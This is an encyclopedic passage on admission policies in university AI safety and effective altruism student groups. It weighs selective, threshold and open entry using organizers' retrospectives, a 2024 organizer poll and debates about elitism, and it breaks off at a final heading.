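# Selective or Open Admission in University AI Safety and Effective Altruism Groups

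## How student groups admit members and what advice they receive

Effective altruism and AI safety groups are university clubs that introduce students to a set of problems and try to help some of them start careers working on them. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how people can do the most good with their careers and money. AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many AI safety groups began inside EA groups and later became more independent. By 2024 there were about 70 AI safety groups worldwide, up from almost none a few years earlier.

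Most members join through a free reading programme that organizers usually call an intro fellowship. Participants follow a set curriculum, typically for six to eight weeks, and discuss it weekly in a small section with a facilitator, often an older student. *Introductory fellowship*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives a range of 6–10 weeks, with 3–10 people per section. The name misleads outsiders, since participants receive no stipend or post. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that supports EA groups and runs the movement's conferences, dropped the word "fellowship" for its own online version in 2021. A reply under *There will now be EA Virtual Programs every month* explained that the word brings to mind a highly selective, intensive programme with funding attached.

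Student groups that are free to join and want members still have practical reasons to require applications. Harvard's AI safety group, AISST, tells applicants to its Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship that it will ask for their availability to form sections and may group them by previous experience. Facilitators are also scarce. In early 2021, six former participants volunteered to lead sections for Yale's EA group, and two of its organizers, McCurdy and Woodside, estimated that the group could take at most 30 people. Many groups also pay for dinner and printed readings.

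The other reason for selecting members is the clubs' purpose. In guidance last updated in October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism told organizers that most of a group's impact comes from "talented, altruistic and truth-seeking individuals" who go into careers with large positive effects. An organizer who believes this will think that a place in the programme does much more good when it goes to some applicants than to others, and will be tempted to select among them.

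Some groups use selective admission, turning away applicants who could take part because the organizers judge others more able or more motivated. Others use open admission, taking everyone who applies and can commit the time, as long as there are places. Others use threshold admission, setting a fixed minimum standard and taking everyone who meets it, whatever share of the applicants that is.

### Where the filtering happens

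Selection begins before anyone applies, because where a group advertises affects who applies. Brown EA put notices in the daily email to all students at the university twice a week for the month before the deadline, and traced 38% of its applications to them. Another 20% came from the activities fair, where most visitors to the table were first-years. This is about as widely as a group can advertise on campus, and it brought in 89 applications one summer, 31 in the autumn and 47 in the spring. A group that advertises only on the mailing list of an advanced machine learning course will attract a different set of applicants, even though it hasn't rejected anyone.

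Application forms vary a good deal in length. Columbia EA advertised a six-minute application in autumn 2025 and promised decisions the day after the deadline, which leaves little time to compare applicants. The Hague EA's *Want to be an Effective Altruist?* asks applicants for about 30 minutes but describes the process as "not very selective". A longer form can reduce the number of applicants even if nobody scores the answers, because less committed people do not finish it.

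Most prerequisites are for technical AI safety programmes. AISST expects participants to know basic machine learning concepts, such as deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for what it does well). Some other groups admit only students in their third year or above who have taken an introductory machine learning course. By contrast, Durham AI Safety's *Our Programs* describes introductory seminars that require no technical background and encourage "dumb" questions.

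Interviews take the most organizer time. In summer 2020 Yale's EA group, working with organizers from McGill and Northeastern, received 80 applications for 16 places in an online fellowship. *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* describes how the four organizers chose participants. They hid the applicants' names and scored each form, mostly from 1 to 5, on qualities such as altruism, open-mindedness and enthusiasm. One criterion favoured people who were new to EA, because the organizers expected them to learn more. Each organizer read 40 applications, and the first meeting took 3.8 hours. They then invited 44 people to interviews of at least half an hour, and asked them to read an introduction to EA beforehand and bring reactions and disagreements. McCurdy and Woodside later counted 40 interviews, so the organizers spent at least 20 hours interviewing. Each organizer then picked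 four or five favourites from the people they had interviewed, using the scores as a guide.

The last stage of selection comes after the programme, when participants apply to become members. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, members have an office open day and night, computing resources, weekly research discussions and technical training with hired teaching assistants. Applicants should have finished the intro fellowship or have equivalent experience. The application takes about an hour and includes a technical part, and the group's executive board reviews each case. Harvard's group, AISST, also holds members to what it calls a "high bar", with separate technical and policy applications for people who have finished its intro programmes. At Cambridge in England, CAISH's *Membership Application* offers members priority for office space and for a winter workshop. Students rejected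 at this stage have still taken the course. Open entry to the intro fellowship followed by selection for membership is known as staged selection.

### Harvard and MIT, 2022 to 2026

The first large admissions round at Harvard and MIT, in autumn 2022, shows how much sorting an acceptance rate can leave out. At the start of the semester, about 15 students from the two universities were meeting weekly to read papers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Three months later there were two large organizations. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) reports that more than 230 people applied to the groups' intro fellowship and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly sections.

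Roughly 57% of applicants enrolled, but the organizers had aimed their advertising at the students they considered most promising. They promoted the programme on the course sites, Slack channels and mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and asked well-connected members to message their friends directly. They pitched alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and put less weight on its ethical importance. They did not report how many of the other hundred applicants they rejected and how many did not take up a place.

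Attrition then reduced the numbers nearly as much as admission had. About 60 of the 130 participants were still attending when the organizers wrote, so about 70 had left, compared with about 100 people who had applied but never enrolled. Losses were heavier at MIT. The organizers suggested possible reasons, including a later start, the lack of an office and fewer friends taking part together. They also noticed that many participants most liked the recent work on the inner workings of neural networks, which the curriculum did not reach until the seventh and eighth weeks, after many people had left. None of this is much evidence about whether the groups admitted the right applicants.

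The organizers selected again among those who stayed. They introduced participants with both strong interest and technical skill to professional researchers. Many of the most engaged participants attended one of two retreats, which drew 85 people in total. This account comes from the organizers themselves, who wrote it partly to recruit mentors and advertise jobs at a partner organization.

The two groups' admission policies have since diverged. For autumn 2026, MIT AI Alignment described its intro fellowship as open to anyone, with preference for MIT students. It especially encouraged people with machine learning experience to apply but required no background. It gave no acceptance rate, so "open to anyone" may mean only that anyone can apply. Harvard's group is still openly selective. Its page for spring 2026 applicants mentions over a hundred applications each semester "in the past", of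 which it accepted around half, but the page lists no round later than autumn 2023, so the figure may be old. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* gives almost identical numbers for the policy programme, where previous work in the area helps but is not required. Membership has still grown. The Harvard Crimson counted 35 members and roughly 50 fellows in 2023, and by 2025 the group put its membership at about 95.

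### Yale's advice and CEA's silence

The fullest early advice in favour of selecting applicants came from Yale. Joshua Monrad's *A guide to effective altruism fellowships*, based on the Yale group's experience, described the traits to look for in applicants, although Monrad conceded to a reader that the organizers had still relied on intuition to some extent. The 2020 retrospective went further, recommending a selective fellowship and urging groups to interview even when they had few applicants, partly because an interview signals that the programme has high standards.

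McCurdy and Woodside withdrew the recommendation a few months later, after they found no correlation between the group's interview scores and how involved participants became. They proposed instead that Yale accept everyone who completed the whole application, attended the interview, could commit the time and had said nothing directly at odds with EA. If more than 30 people qualified, students about to graduate would have priority, then first-years, who were still choosing their activities and subjects. The rest would be guaranteed a place in a later cohort if they reapplied.

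Yale stopped being selective but kept the form and the interview, because the organizers thought these set the tone and put off people who could not commit. The new advice was tentative and applied to groups with room for more participants. In the comments, the two organizers added that other groups might benefit from selecting, even by Yale's criteria, though they had no evidence that the criteria had helped at Yale. They also planned to test a new checkbox-based scoring system and said they would probably become selective again if it worked better.

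McCurdy was soon advising groups from inside CEA. In March 2022, McCurdy and the CEA Groups Team (2022), in *CEA's University Group Accelerator Program*, invited new EA groups to apply for mentoring, organizer stipends and help with a first intro programme. CEA does not appear to publish any rule on whom groups should accept into an intro fellowship. Its closest guidance, from 2023, is about what to run after the fellowship. In it, CEA warns against giving many people a very basic understanding of EA when it might do more good to develop "a slightly smaller group". A group could follow that advice with either open or selective admission to the fellowship itself. Organizers can also send people they have no room for to CEA's online programme.

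More is known about how CEA treats students who apply to its conferences. A group organizer who said they had been "wildly miscalibrated" about the odds asked the team behind EA Global, the main conference series, for its acceptance rates. EA Global accepted about three-quarters of undergraduate applicants in 2024, and about half of first-time undergraduate applicants to its 2025 Bay Area conference. EAGx, a regional series with broader standards, accepted about 82% of all undergraduate applicants and 76% of first-timers across 2024 and 2025. *How CEA approaches applications to our programs* (Labenz, 2022) describes the decisions as partly subjective, based on factors such as how well an applicant seems to understand EA and how much they would benefit from the event. In a reply to that post, Guy Raveh complained that CEA had declined to reveal its admissions criteria for fear that people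 would game them, which left the community unable to oversee the policy. CEA designs EA Global for a narrower audience than the movement as a whole, so these rates offer little guidance to an organizer filling a beginners' reading group.

### What AI safety organizers told each other

AI safety groups have their own advice, which tends in the opposite direction from Yale's. In 2024 a few organizers compiled a guide from the experience of 13 university groups. They held a virtual meeting in June and collected written retrospectives from seven universities over the summer. In August, about 15 organizers voted on their list of claims at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups. The votes on admission were as follows.

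| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed | Wanted to discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be selective for the intro fellowship (for example, accept under 50%) | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 | all |
| Be selective in membership, hold members-only events and remove inactive members | all | none | 1 |
| Start people on something shorter than an intro fellowship | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Talent here means relevant skill or promise, and motivation means commitment to the programme and concern about the problem. The claim about talent included the example that a group should refuse a technical place to someone who is very keen to learn but has no experience of computer science or machine learning. Most of the organizers did not agree. So they wanted selective admission, but most did not want prior technical training to decide who got in. The written guide is less definite than the vote on this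 point. It describes the question as uncertain, notes that practice varies, and reports a consensus that groups should admit particularly exciting applicants whatever the formal requirements.

The guide marks the case for selective intro programmes "very confident", but adds conditions that weaken it considerably. Organizers stressed that a group should set a threshold for skill and motivation rather than aim for a fixed acceptance rate. Groups following this advice might accept a third of applicants on one campus and nearly all of them on another.

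The other condition was a large enough applicant pool, which many groups lack. Joris P reported for CEA's groups team, in *Joris P's quick takes*, that EA groups receiving extra help through a CEA pilot scheme averaged 32 intro applications each in autumn 2024, up from 14 the year before. A group that accepted fewer than half of 32 applicants would have at most 15 participants before anyone dropped out, and a group with 14 applicants would have at most six. Harvard, with a hundred or more applicants, can reject half and still fill several sections.

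Appearing exclusive attracts students to groups at some universities but harms groups at others, where people expect clubs to admit anyone. Organizers did not want their membership rules to differ much from what was normal at their own university. They agreed that finishing an intro programme was a sensible minimum but differed on how much more to require. Some groups accept almost every graduate of the programme who applies.

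The poll records what experienced organizers believed in 2024, three years after Yale's retraction. The voters all ran groups, and the compilers described the groups they consulted as among the top ones in the world, so small and struggling groups probably had little say. Applicants rejected by such groups had no say. Only 11 of the 15 or so voters took a side on intro selectivity. The compilers called the results "rough early guesses", and nobody at the workshop presented data on whether selective groups had done better.

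### Who selects the organizers

Group organizers also go through selection, which now comes with funding. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of both EA and AI safety, used to fund AI safety groups through its University Organizer Fellowship. In 2025 it handed that work to Kairos, a nonprofit that already mentored organizers. Kairos said when it launched that its mentoring programme had begun in CEA's groups team. The programme went on to support organizers at more than 35 universities. Kairos combined the mentoring and funding in the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives each group $500 to start with and then a budget that its organizers draft with their mentors. Kairos said that the bar for entry and the level of funding would stay close to Open Philanthropy's. EA groups still apply to CEA.

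Admission at this level is selective. Pathfinder calls itself a selective fellowship, and its autumn 2026 application takes about an hour and includes recorded answers to two questions. A Kairos-funded project led by Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog, who each founded a university group, looks for people to start groups at universities that have none. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had listed finding such founders among the jobs with no clear owner. Chin and Rodskog explain in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (2026) that they search LinkedIn, Reddit and online AI safety communities, ask their contacts for names, and then hold a short call to judge qualities including a candidate's agency and commitment to the mission.

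Kairos appears to have published nothing on whom those organizers should admit. Pathfinder's listed workshop topics include campus outreach, involving graduate students and facilitating courses in person. Participants can also use a Resource Center with dozens of articles on building and managing a group. If Kairos has a view on selective admission, organizers will find it there or hear it from their mentors. According to *Start an AI Safety Group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, these mentors have typically run a group of their own for at least a year.

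## The case for selecting on talent and commitment

Most organizers who took a side in the 2024 poll wanted selective intro fellowships, but organizers who favor selection can want quite different students. Some look for commitment, because they want everyone in a section to attend and do the reading. Others look for technical skill, and a few would prioritize graduate students and working researchers over most undergraduates.

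### A small, committed cohort

Before Yale's EA group gave up selective admission in 2021, its organizers believed that a few half-hearted participants could harm the programme for everyone else. They wrote in *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* that people with poor attendance can set norms that a group does not want. A participant who knows that somebody else missed out on the place also has more reason to turn up. The organizers also valued small numbers because they could get to know each participant and needed only a few facilitators, whom they could trust to be friendly and well informed.

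In summer 2020, the organizers chose 16 people from 80 applicants. One decided not to take part, and the other 15 all finished, with average attendance of 95%. In a normal semester at Yale, one or two people dropped out or missed more than two meetings. The organizers had also hoped to find leaders for new groups at McGill and Northeastern. Five of the six Northeastern participants and four of the five from McGill joined their groups' boards, as did the only participant from Yale. A normal Yale cohort produced two or three board members.

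Selective admission probably explains little of this improvement, because Yale's ordinary fellowships were selective too. The organizers told interviewees that they could take only 15 people a semester, and they recalled discussing at length in earlier rounds who should get the last place. They named several things that made the summer unusual. It was the first summer of the pandemic, when students had lost internships, had spare time and wanted company. Fewer participants than usual were about to graduate. The organizers talked about running EA groups throughout the programme, including in the admission interviews, and 14 of the 15 participants signed up for at least one individual meeting with an organizer. New groups probably also had more board seats to fill than Yale did.

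Most of the benefits on Yale's list would have come from a small cohort even if the organizers had chosen applicants at random. Only the hoped-for benefit of keeping out unengaged people depends on identifying which applicants will engage. When Yale later looked for a link between interview scores and engagement, it did not find one, which weakens that part of the case but not the rest.

More recent figures from Georgia Tech's AI safety group fit the argument for a committed cohort a little better. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues, July 2026) reports that the group accepted about 36% of applicants to its policy fellowship over the year and 53% of applicants to its technical one. Policy sections finished at 85% of their starting size and technical sections at 50%. The more selective programme kept a larger share of its participants, but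 it also taught a different subject to a different mix of students. Comparing autumn, when the group accepted a third of all applicants, with spring, when it accepted more than three-quarters, would be better evidence of selection's effect, but the organizers did not report attendance by semester. They now suggest starting technical sections with 10–12 people, so that the five or six they consider ideal remain after the others leave.

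### Able people attract able people

A student who had run marketing for Columbia's EA group noticed that posters inviting people to talk about AI brought in applicants, but not talented machine learning students. The marketer concluded that ambitious students want to build their careers and will join a club that helps them, and proposed that AI safety groups imitate Machine Learning at Berkeley, a student club whose roughly 50 members spend 15 hours a week on courses and projects. The club admits about 7% of applicants and pays nobody, including its organizers. Its projects often lead to published papers, and members get to work with other ambitious people. Under the proposal, AI safety groups would still discuss catastrophic risk, but those discussions would no longer be the main attraction.

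Some testimony supports the view that able peers matter. For *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) asked people in the field what had led them there. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, had joined a reading group at Harvard. Kaufman said that being around smart people who planned careers in AI safety was probably necessary for considering one seriously. Bergal also reported a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. A quarter of them listed a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers, more than listed anything else. Coefficient Giving funds such groups, ran the survey and found some respondents through organizations that recruit people into the field. The answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022 and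 do not separate selective groups from open ones.

Groups without impressive members have the opposite problem. An organizer at the University of British Columbia, writing in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, saw little sign that participants were changing their career plans. One suggested reason was that the group had no success stories like those of Harvard and Berkeley, where some alumni have great AI safety jobs. Rejecting applicants would not give a new group such alumni. Machine Learning at Berkeley may well be selective because many students want the papers and contacts it offers.

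The Columbia marketer's second idea does not need a low acceptance rate. A group could let many people try research and invest in those who did well, instead of predicting who would be good at it. A demanding technical course would show who was driven. Organizers at the University of Southern California were already testing a curriculum full of technical projects, and in their first semester they attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds.

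The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative tried something similar, with poor results. It set up groups to work through ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers, and offered mentoring on request. In 2025, Yixiong and Parv reported in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that eight people had joined and that most of them planned to become full-time safety researchers. A year later, about 40 people had taken part, but only two still worked with the group. The Initiative replaced the scheme with workshops lasting two or three hours, which it found needed far fewer resources and were about as useful for motivated students. The organizers blamed the lack of contact more than the difficulty of the material. Some of the others may have done safety work elsewhere. Still, when nearly everyone leaves a hard course, its organizers cannot easily tell whether a student lacked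 commitment or was just busy that semester.

Selecting for technical skill also raises the question of what students will do with the training. An organizer from Oxford's AI safety group pointed out that machine learning students are very keen to get research projects. A group that offered projects to newcomers might attract and train people mainly interested in making AI systems more powerful. For this reason, the Oxford group offered projects only after a round of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on AI risk.

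The marketer called this a good point and suggested starting with a research training programme of readings and coding assignments. Organizers could use it to judge how much participants cared about safety before admitting anyone to a research project. The marketer also expected the club's social life to influence people if organizers often talked about AI risk and invited safety researchers to dinner. This is a reasonable answer, but organizers would again have to judge motivation, which a test of hard work was supposed to make unnecessary, and students who want a publication have good reason to sound concerned about safety.

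Stanford's organizers planned to select in much the same order. In *The Tree of Life* (2022), Mukobi proposed choosing safety-minded students after the reading groups and only then offering them technical training. Mukobi argued that the programme would be worthwhile even if it produced as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, because so few people worked on safety. A reader of Bergal's post later illustrated this with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each group would increase the first by 5% and the second by 50%.

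In the same discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, said that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. MATS trains people who chose to apply to a safety programme, so the ratio for an undergraduate club could be much worse. Headcounts can also mislead because some people have far more influence than others. Another commenter suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of earlier efforts to get people working on AI risk, and that those efforts have probably done more harm than good if these companies are counted among their results. Others replied that the same efforts had also built the movement that takes these risks seriously. If a handful of founders can matter that much, a group that selects for exceptional ability has to be especially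 careful about motivation.

### Scarce organizer time

Student organizers have little time, since they have degrees to finish and many also want to do AI safety work themselves. Khire and colleagues argue that people need frequent contact with someone in the field before they will consider changing careers, so they advise organizers to spend their time on a few highly motivated members. Georgia Tech's leaders hold about four individual meetings a week with newcomers. One student became an organizer within about a week of having dinner with one, and is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models. More than 15 members found paid fellowships or full-time jobs in the year the retrospective covers.

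These organizers do much of their selection during the intro fellowship, when they can see how people think and whether they are reliable. They are less confident about admissions, calling selection noisy and saying they missed several great applicants in the autumn because they had no room. They advise running more fellowships when there are enough promising applicants. This is a good argument for being selective about whom to mentor, but a much weaker one for turning people away from a reading group.

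Mukobi's estimate of an organizer's week shows why the two differ. In ten hours, an organizer could lead two reading groups of eight students (four hours), hold five half-hour individual meetings (two and a half hours) and run an event (three and a half hours). Each reading group student therefore takes 15 minutes of an organizer's time a week, and each individual meeting takes 30. Admission also takes time. On Mukobi's figures, Yale's organizers spent enough time on interviews in summer 2020 to lead another section of eight students for at least ten weeks.

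Besides hours, a section needs a facilitator who knows the subject and is good with people. Yixiong and Parv recommended paying facilitators to attract qualified ones. A group with the money to do this can add places without asking more of its organizers, but it still has to find the facilitators.

Some people think that the field needs a few exceptional researchers and that a large programme wastes effort on everyone else. Mukobi replied that reaching more students helps find more exceptional ones. That works only if some of those exceptional students would not have discovered AI safety by themselves, which Mukobi thought especially likely outside technical research. Mukobi also expected governance, operations and security to need many good people as well as a few outstanding ones.

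### Short timelines

"Timelines" are estimates of how soon AI will be able to do most human work. If that is only a few years away, a first-year student may graduate too late to help. Thorsteinson (2025) drew this conclusion in *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, after a workshop for organizers that January. Thorsteinson cited the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2027, AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs people then did entirely remotely. Thorsteinson expected human safety researchers to be largely obsolete after that point, and therefore recommended that groups prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two to three years, and run selective training for them. Thorsteinson suggested that technically skilled students who would need longer could go into AI governance, where they would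 have less to learn before they could contribute.

A commenter replied that Thorsteinson overstated the advantage of graduate students. The commenter said that people with little experience in AI safety had often done some of the best work, and that undergraduates would often look more promising over two years. Thorsteinson found this encouraging, since undergraduates are easier to involve. Neither offered data. Georgia Tech's organizers, who were turning towards graduate students around the same time, thought a good first-year would need at least two years to become skilled enough for industry. Even by that estimate, some first-years would be ready within Thorsteinson's two to three years.

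An organizer at the University of Chicago made a different case for beginners in the comments on Yixiong and Parv's post. SPAR, a remote programme that matches students with research mentors, had become so competitive that an impressive first-year with no research experience would probably not get in. A university group could provide that first experience, with experienced organizers managing the projects and outside mentors giving a little time. The organizer estimated that this could bring a student about a year closer to being qualified for a safety organization, though becoming qualified would still take three years or more in total. That is too slow if timelines are very short. But the organizer argued that student groups should plan for timelines of five years or longer, because they can achieve much more in that case. The organizer admitted to being biased, having always thought short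 timelines much less likely than most other organizers did. Three Chicago students who took short timelines seriously had already dropped out of college.

Georgia Tech's organizers were not fully persuaded. They wanted to keep first research projects for the best people, working in highly competent teams. They also found that more than 95% of the new undergraduates who volunteered for research with them already had some exposure to technical research. They thought a student's first published work on AI safety made more difference than that first exposure. The two groups may disagree because they meet different students.

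People still disagreed about this in 2026. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that half of those who began studying AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at AI research. The commenter would already give less priority to recruiting beginners. One person replied that much useful work lies outside research, such as policy and explaining the risks to the public, and the commenter agreed that the argument applied much less there. Another replied that some university students do useful work within a year of getting involved. New programmes reflect both views. *Building the field of AI safety*, an EA Forum index, lists an August 2026 announcement of a workshop for experienced professionals moving into the field. On the student side, Kairos announced in September that it had raised $50 million.

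An organizer convinced by all four arguments still has to decide whom to accept, because the arguments can favour different applicants. A first-year who has read widely about AI risk but cannot program might be ideal for Yale's kind of cohort, yet would struggle to join a club like Machine Learning at Berkeley. A doctoral student with strong technical skills and little free time would be a strong candidate by Thorsteinson's criteria, but might miss half the meetings. Georgia Tech's admissions figures suggest that the gap between undergraduates and graduate students widens when places are short. In autumn 2025 its technical fellowship accepted 27% of undergraduate applicants and 50% of master's and doctoral applicants. In spring, with fewer applications, the rates were 76% and 80%. The organizers did not say whether they had favoured graduate students as such or had chosen the most skilled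 applicants, many of whom were graduate students.

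## The case for open groups, and for selecting later

Student groups rarely find out what happens to the people they reject. In a 2026 essay, an organizer at UCLA's AI safety club described a friend who cared enough about the subject to spend more than two hours applying to the club's intro fellowship. After the club rejected the application, the friend lost interest completely and went into ordinary machine learning engineering.

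The organizer told this story to argue that the field should be more welcoming, and the friend might have drifted away in any case. Two other cases in the essay complicate the lesson. Another friend got into the fellowship and even came to board meetings, but was then rejected by outside programmes and is now busy with a part-time software internship. The organizer had probably faced more rejection than either friend but stayed, and went from never having trained an AI model to joining SPAR within six months. The organizer mainly credited older club members, who gave advice and encouragement when applications failed. If that is right, a rejection from the club may do unusual harm, because it also cuts a student off from the people who could help them through later rejections.

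Yale's EA organizers knew of only about three people who became involved in any way after the group rejected them, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. The organizers suspected that rejection put people off and that the fellowship itself got people engaged.

A sympathetic reader of the UCLA essay was less sure that wider recruitment was the answer. The reader thought a lot of money was spent attracting people to AI safety, but many of them then got no help to work on it. The reader had also heard others compare the field to a pyramid scheme. On this view, an open group spares students a rejection at university, but they are likely to face several after they graduate.

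### Who a demanding application lets in

A very long application form is a possible compromise, since it reduces the number of applicants without the group rejecting anybody. Someone suggested this in the comments on the Yale organizers' 2021 post about their interview scores. One reply was that students keen enough to finish such a form would mostly have become involved anyway, so the group would make little difference to them.

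For example, suppose a keen applicant has a 70% chance of becoming active after the fellowship and a 60% chance without it, while a merely curious applicant has a 30% chance with it and a 5% chance without it. A place raises the keen applicant's chance of becoming active by 10 percentage points and the curious applicant's by 25. Organizers who look only at who became active will still conclude that they should have admitted more keen people.

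This is a good argument for admitting undecided applicants, but not for admitting everyone. A group with too few places could still select the applicants it expected to change most, as Yale tried to do by favouring people new to EA. The commenters also did not want to exclude students who already agreed with EA, because those students help the other participants.

An organizer from EA Israel objected to long forms for another reason. Drawing on experience of recruiting members and volunteers, they argued that the people a group most wants are often busy and have little reason to read 20 articles or fill in a demanding form about something they may not care about. EA Israel had redesigned its introductory web page to make the reading look like less work. Another organizer had lengthened an application form after participants dropped out or derailed discussions, and decided to shorten it again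 after reading these replies. That risked bringing back problems the organizer had seen to avoid one they had only heard about, and nobody in the exchange had figures on who abandons long forms.

### What people mean by elitism

Critics of selection often call it elitist, a word that covers several complaints with different remedies. In *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?*, Pinsent (2023) asked for the best case for concentrating on the top 1% of people. A commenter named Elizabeth wanted to separate a preference for prestigious universities from a preference for clever people. Student groups can select for one without the other. A club at a state university can select strictly on ability, while a club at Harvard that admits every applicant still recruits only Harvard students.

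*On Elitism in EA* recommends using prestige as a sign of ability when filling senior jobs, finding co-founders and choosing the first organizers of a university group, who are hard to remove later. The post advises against it for entry-level jobs and general conferences, partly because famous universities don't select for altruism. One commenter thought a university's name should count for more in entry-level hiring than in senior hiring, because employers know least about entry-level applicants. That argument barely applies within a student group, because nearly all the applicants go to the same university.

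Another commenter disputed the idea from hiring experience. After screening perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 jobs at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, the commenter had noticed no link between an elite background and success in its tests or in the job. A colleague was surprised, since at least five of the 12 people on one team had been to elite universities. The commenter acknowledged that nobody had analysed the data and that the organization did not collect it for applicants. A quick count found that 13 of 41 research and executive staff had attended a top-25 university, which the commenter conceded might undercut the point. These figures don't show whether applicants from such universities did better than others, because we don't know how many applied.

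Selecting for rare ability can be defended without appealing to prestige. The philosopher Richard Chappell argued, in reply to Pinsent, that in some fields the best person achieves far more than ten merely good people. He thought this was true of philosophy, where rare breakthroughs matter most, and presumed that funders thought the same of AI safety research. Pinsent doubted that it was true of most jobs in EA organizations. They agreed that whether to select this way depends on how much more the very best people achieve, which probably differs between a theorist and an events manager.

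Geoffrey Miller had taught a course on the psychology of effective altruism four times at a large American state university. Miller guessed that three to five of about 80 students could compete for EA research jobs or would be good at public outreach, and attributed this mostly to intelligence. Pinsent asked whether what Miller saw as intelligence was really a feel for EA ideas, and Miller agreed that the concern was legitimate. Even if the estimate is right, Miller made it after hearing the students argue and reading their term papers, and an organizer who has only application forms knows much less about the applicants.

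Miller also thought EA should look beyond elite universities. The University of Texas at Austin has about 41,000 undergraduates and Harvard about 7,000, so Texas may well have more very bright students. Support programmes have more say over this than individual groups do, since open admission at Harvard doesn't help a student in Texas. A commenter on *My Lament to EA* defended the programmes' focus on top universities, pointing out that EA groups elsewhere still get more support than most student clubs.

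Family money also affects who can take part. A critic of *On Elitism in EA* argued that elite universities select partly for wealth. The critic cited research by Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, which found that 20% of Oxford students had jobs, compared with 57% nationally. Student groups can unintentionally add to this selection for wealth, since a two-hour application is harder to fit in for someone who works in the evenings.

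The remaining complaint is about the word "fellowship". *EA Groups Should Rename Intro Fellowships for Better Clarity*, a post by an organizer at Louisiana State University, calls it "inaccurately prestigious" and suggests names such as "seminar", which Georgia Tech's EA group uses. In another discussion, a critic saw no difference between a fellowship and a reading club apart from exclusivity and branding. Someone replied that applying and being accepted makes people feel obliged to attend, and that many smaller groups take every applicant anyway. The critic was happy for groups to set that expectation without exclusivity and under a plainer name. A group can change the name quickly, whatever its admission policy.

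### Does selection make groups narrow-minded?

If organizers give applicants points for seeming receptive to the group's ideas, as Yale's did, critics get lower scores and fewer of them get in. Participants then hear fewer objections. Some of them later become organizers and score new applicants, having rarely heard a good argument against their own views. This can make a group steadily more uniform even if every organizer values open-mindedness.

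Two critiques of EA student groups, often cited by people who worry about this, are mostly about what happens after admission. Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, complained of organizers who read from persuasive scripts, kept records of private conversations without asking, and measured success by the number of "highly engaged" members they produced. Hawking imagined two students, both already admitted, at their first fellowship session. Alice questions the assumptions, gets thanks but no real answer, and leaves unimpressed. Bob has been looking for a purpose and finds one. Organizers who want recruits spend their time on Bob.

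Hawking based part of this on a friend who had a similar experience in an intro fellowship. A commenter called the Alice and Bob example "the merest speculation" and said it was just as easy to imagine a sceptic who joins and an aimless follower who goes elsewhere. James, from the Global Challenges Project, agreed that organizers favour people like Bob but blamed overwork more than targets, since most group leaders have only a few hours a week and it is easier to talk to someone who already agrees.

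*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* discusses choosing participants in only one short passage. Hawking thought that selecting intro fellows for good qualities might be useful but would still miss people whom the group later puts off and people who never apply because they have heard that EA is a cult.

The other critique, *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023), came from a former president of Columbia's EA group. Banerjee recalled asking a fellowship section in its last week which problem was most pressing. One participant said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety, although neither of those two had any background in AI. Banerjee encouraged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced programmes, and did not follow up with the other three. The group had admitted people with a range of views and then narrowed that range by choosing whom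 to encourage.

Banerjee did not ask for open admission, and said a smaller group that reasoned well would be better than one that produced more AI safety researchers. Banerjee also conceded that facilitators may have less influence than the essay suggests, because most people who become highly engaged already held similar views. If so, admitting every applicant would affect who comes to the first meeting more than who stays involved.

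Self-selection starts before anyone applies, and an open group cannot admit students who have already decided to stay away. An organizer in Cambridge, England, reported overhearing about ten groups of three students describe EA as a cult after visiting its stall at a freshers' fair. That was roughly 1% of the perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people who had passed by, but it includes only those whom organizers happened to overhear.

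Openness can also create problems if it makes a group grow quickly. Hawking pointed out that if EA doubled in size every year, half its members would have joined within the past year, and newcomers would be teaching newcomers. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) criticizes CEA for making growth central to its work and worries that the movement has become more ideological.

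Selection can also favour people who argue both sides well. Replying to Banerjee, the head of CEA's university groups team said that the team puts counterarguments to students who want to run groups. One of its most common reasons for declining to support a group is that the organizers agree with EA ideas without really understanding them. Organizers could ask intro applicants for their best objection to one of their own beliefs, and score the quality of the answer. The worry about narrowness is therefore a strong reason not to score applicants on agreement, but a much weaker reason to admit everybody.

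### Rejecting people without losing them

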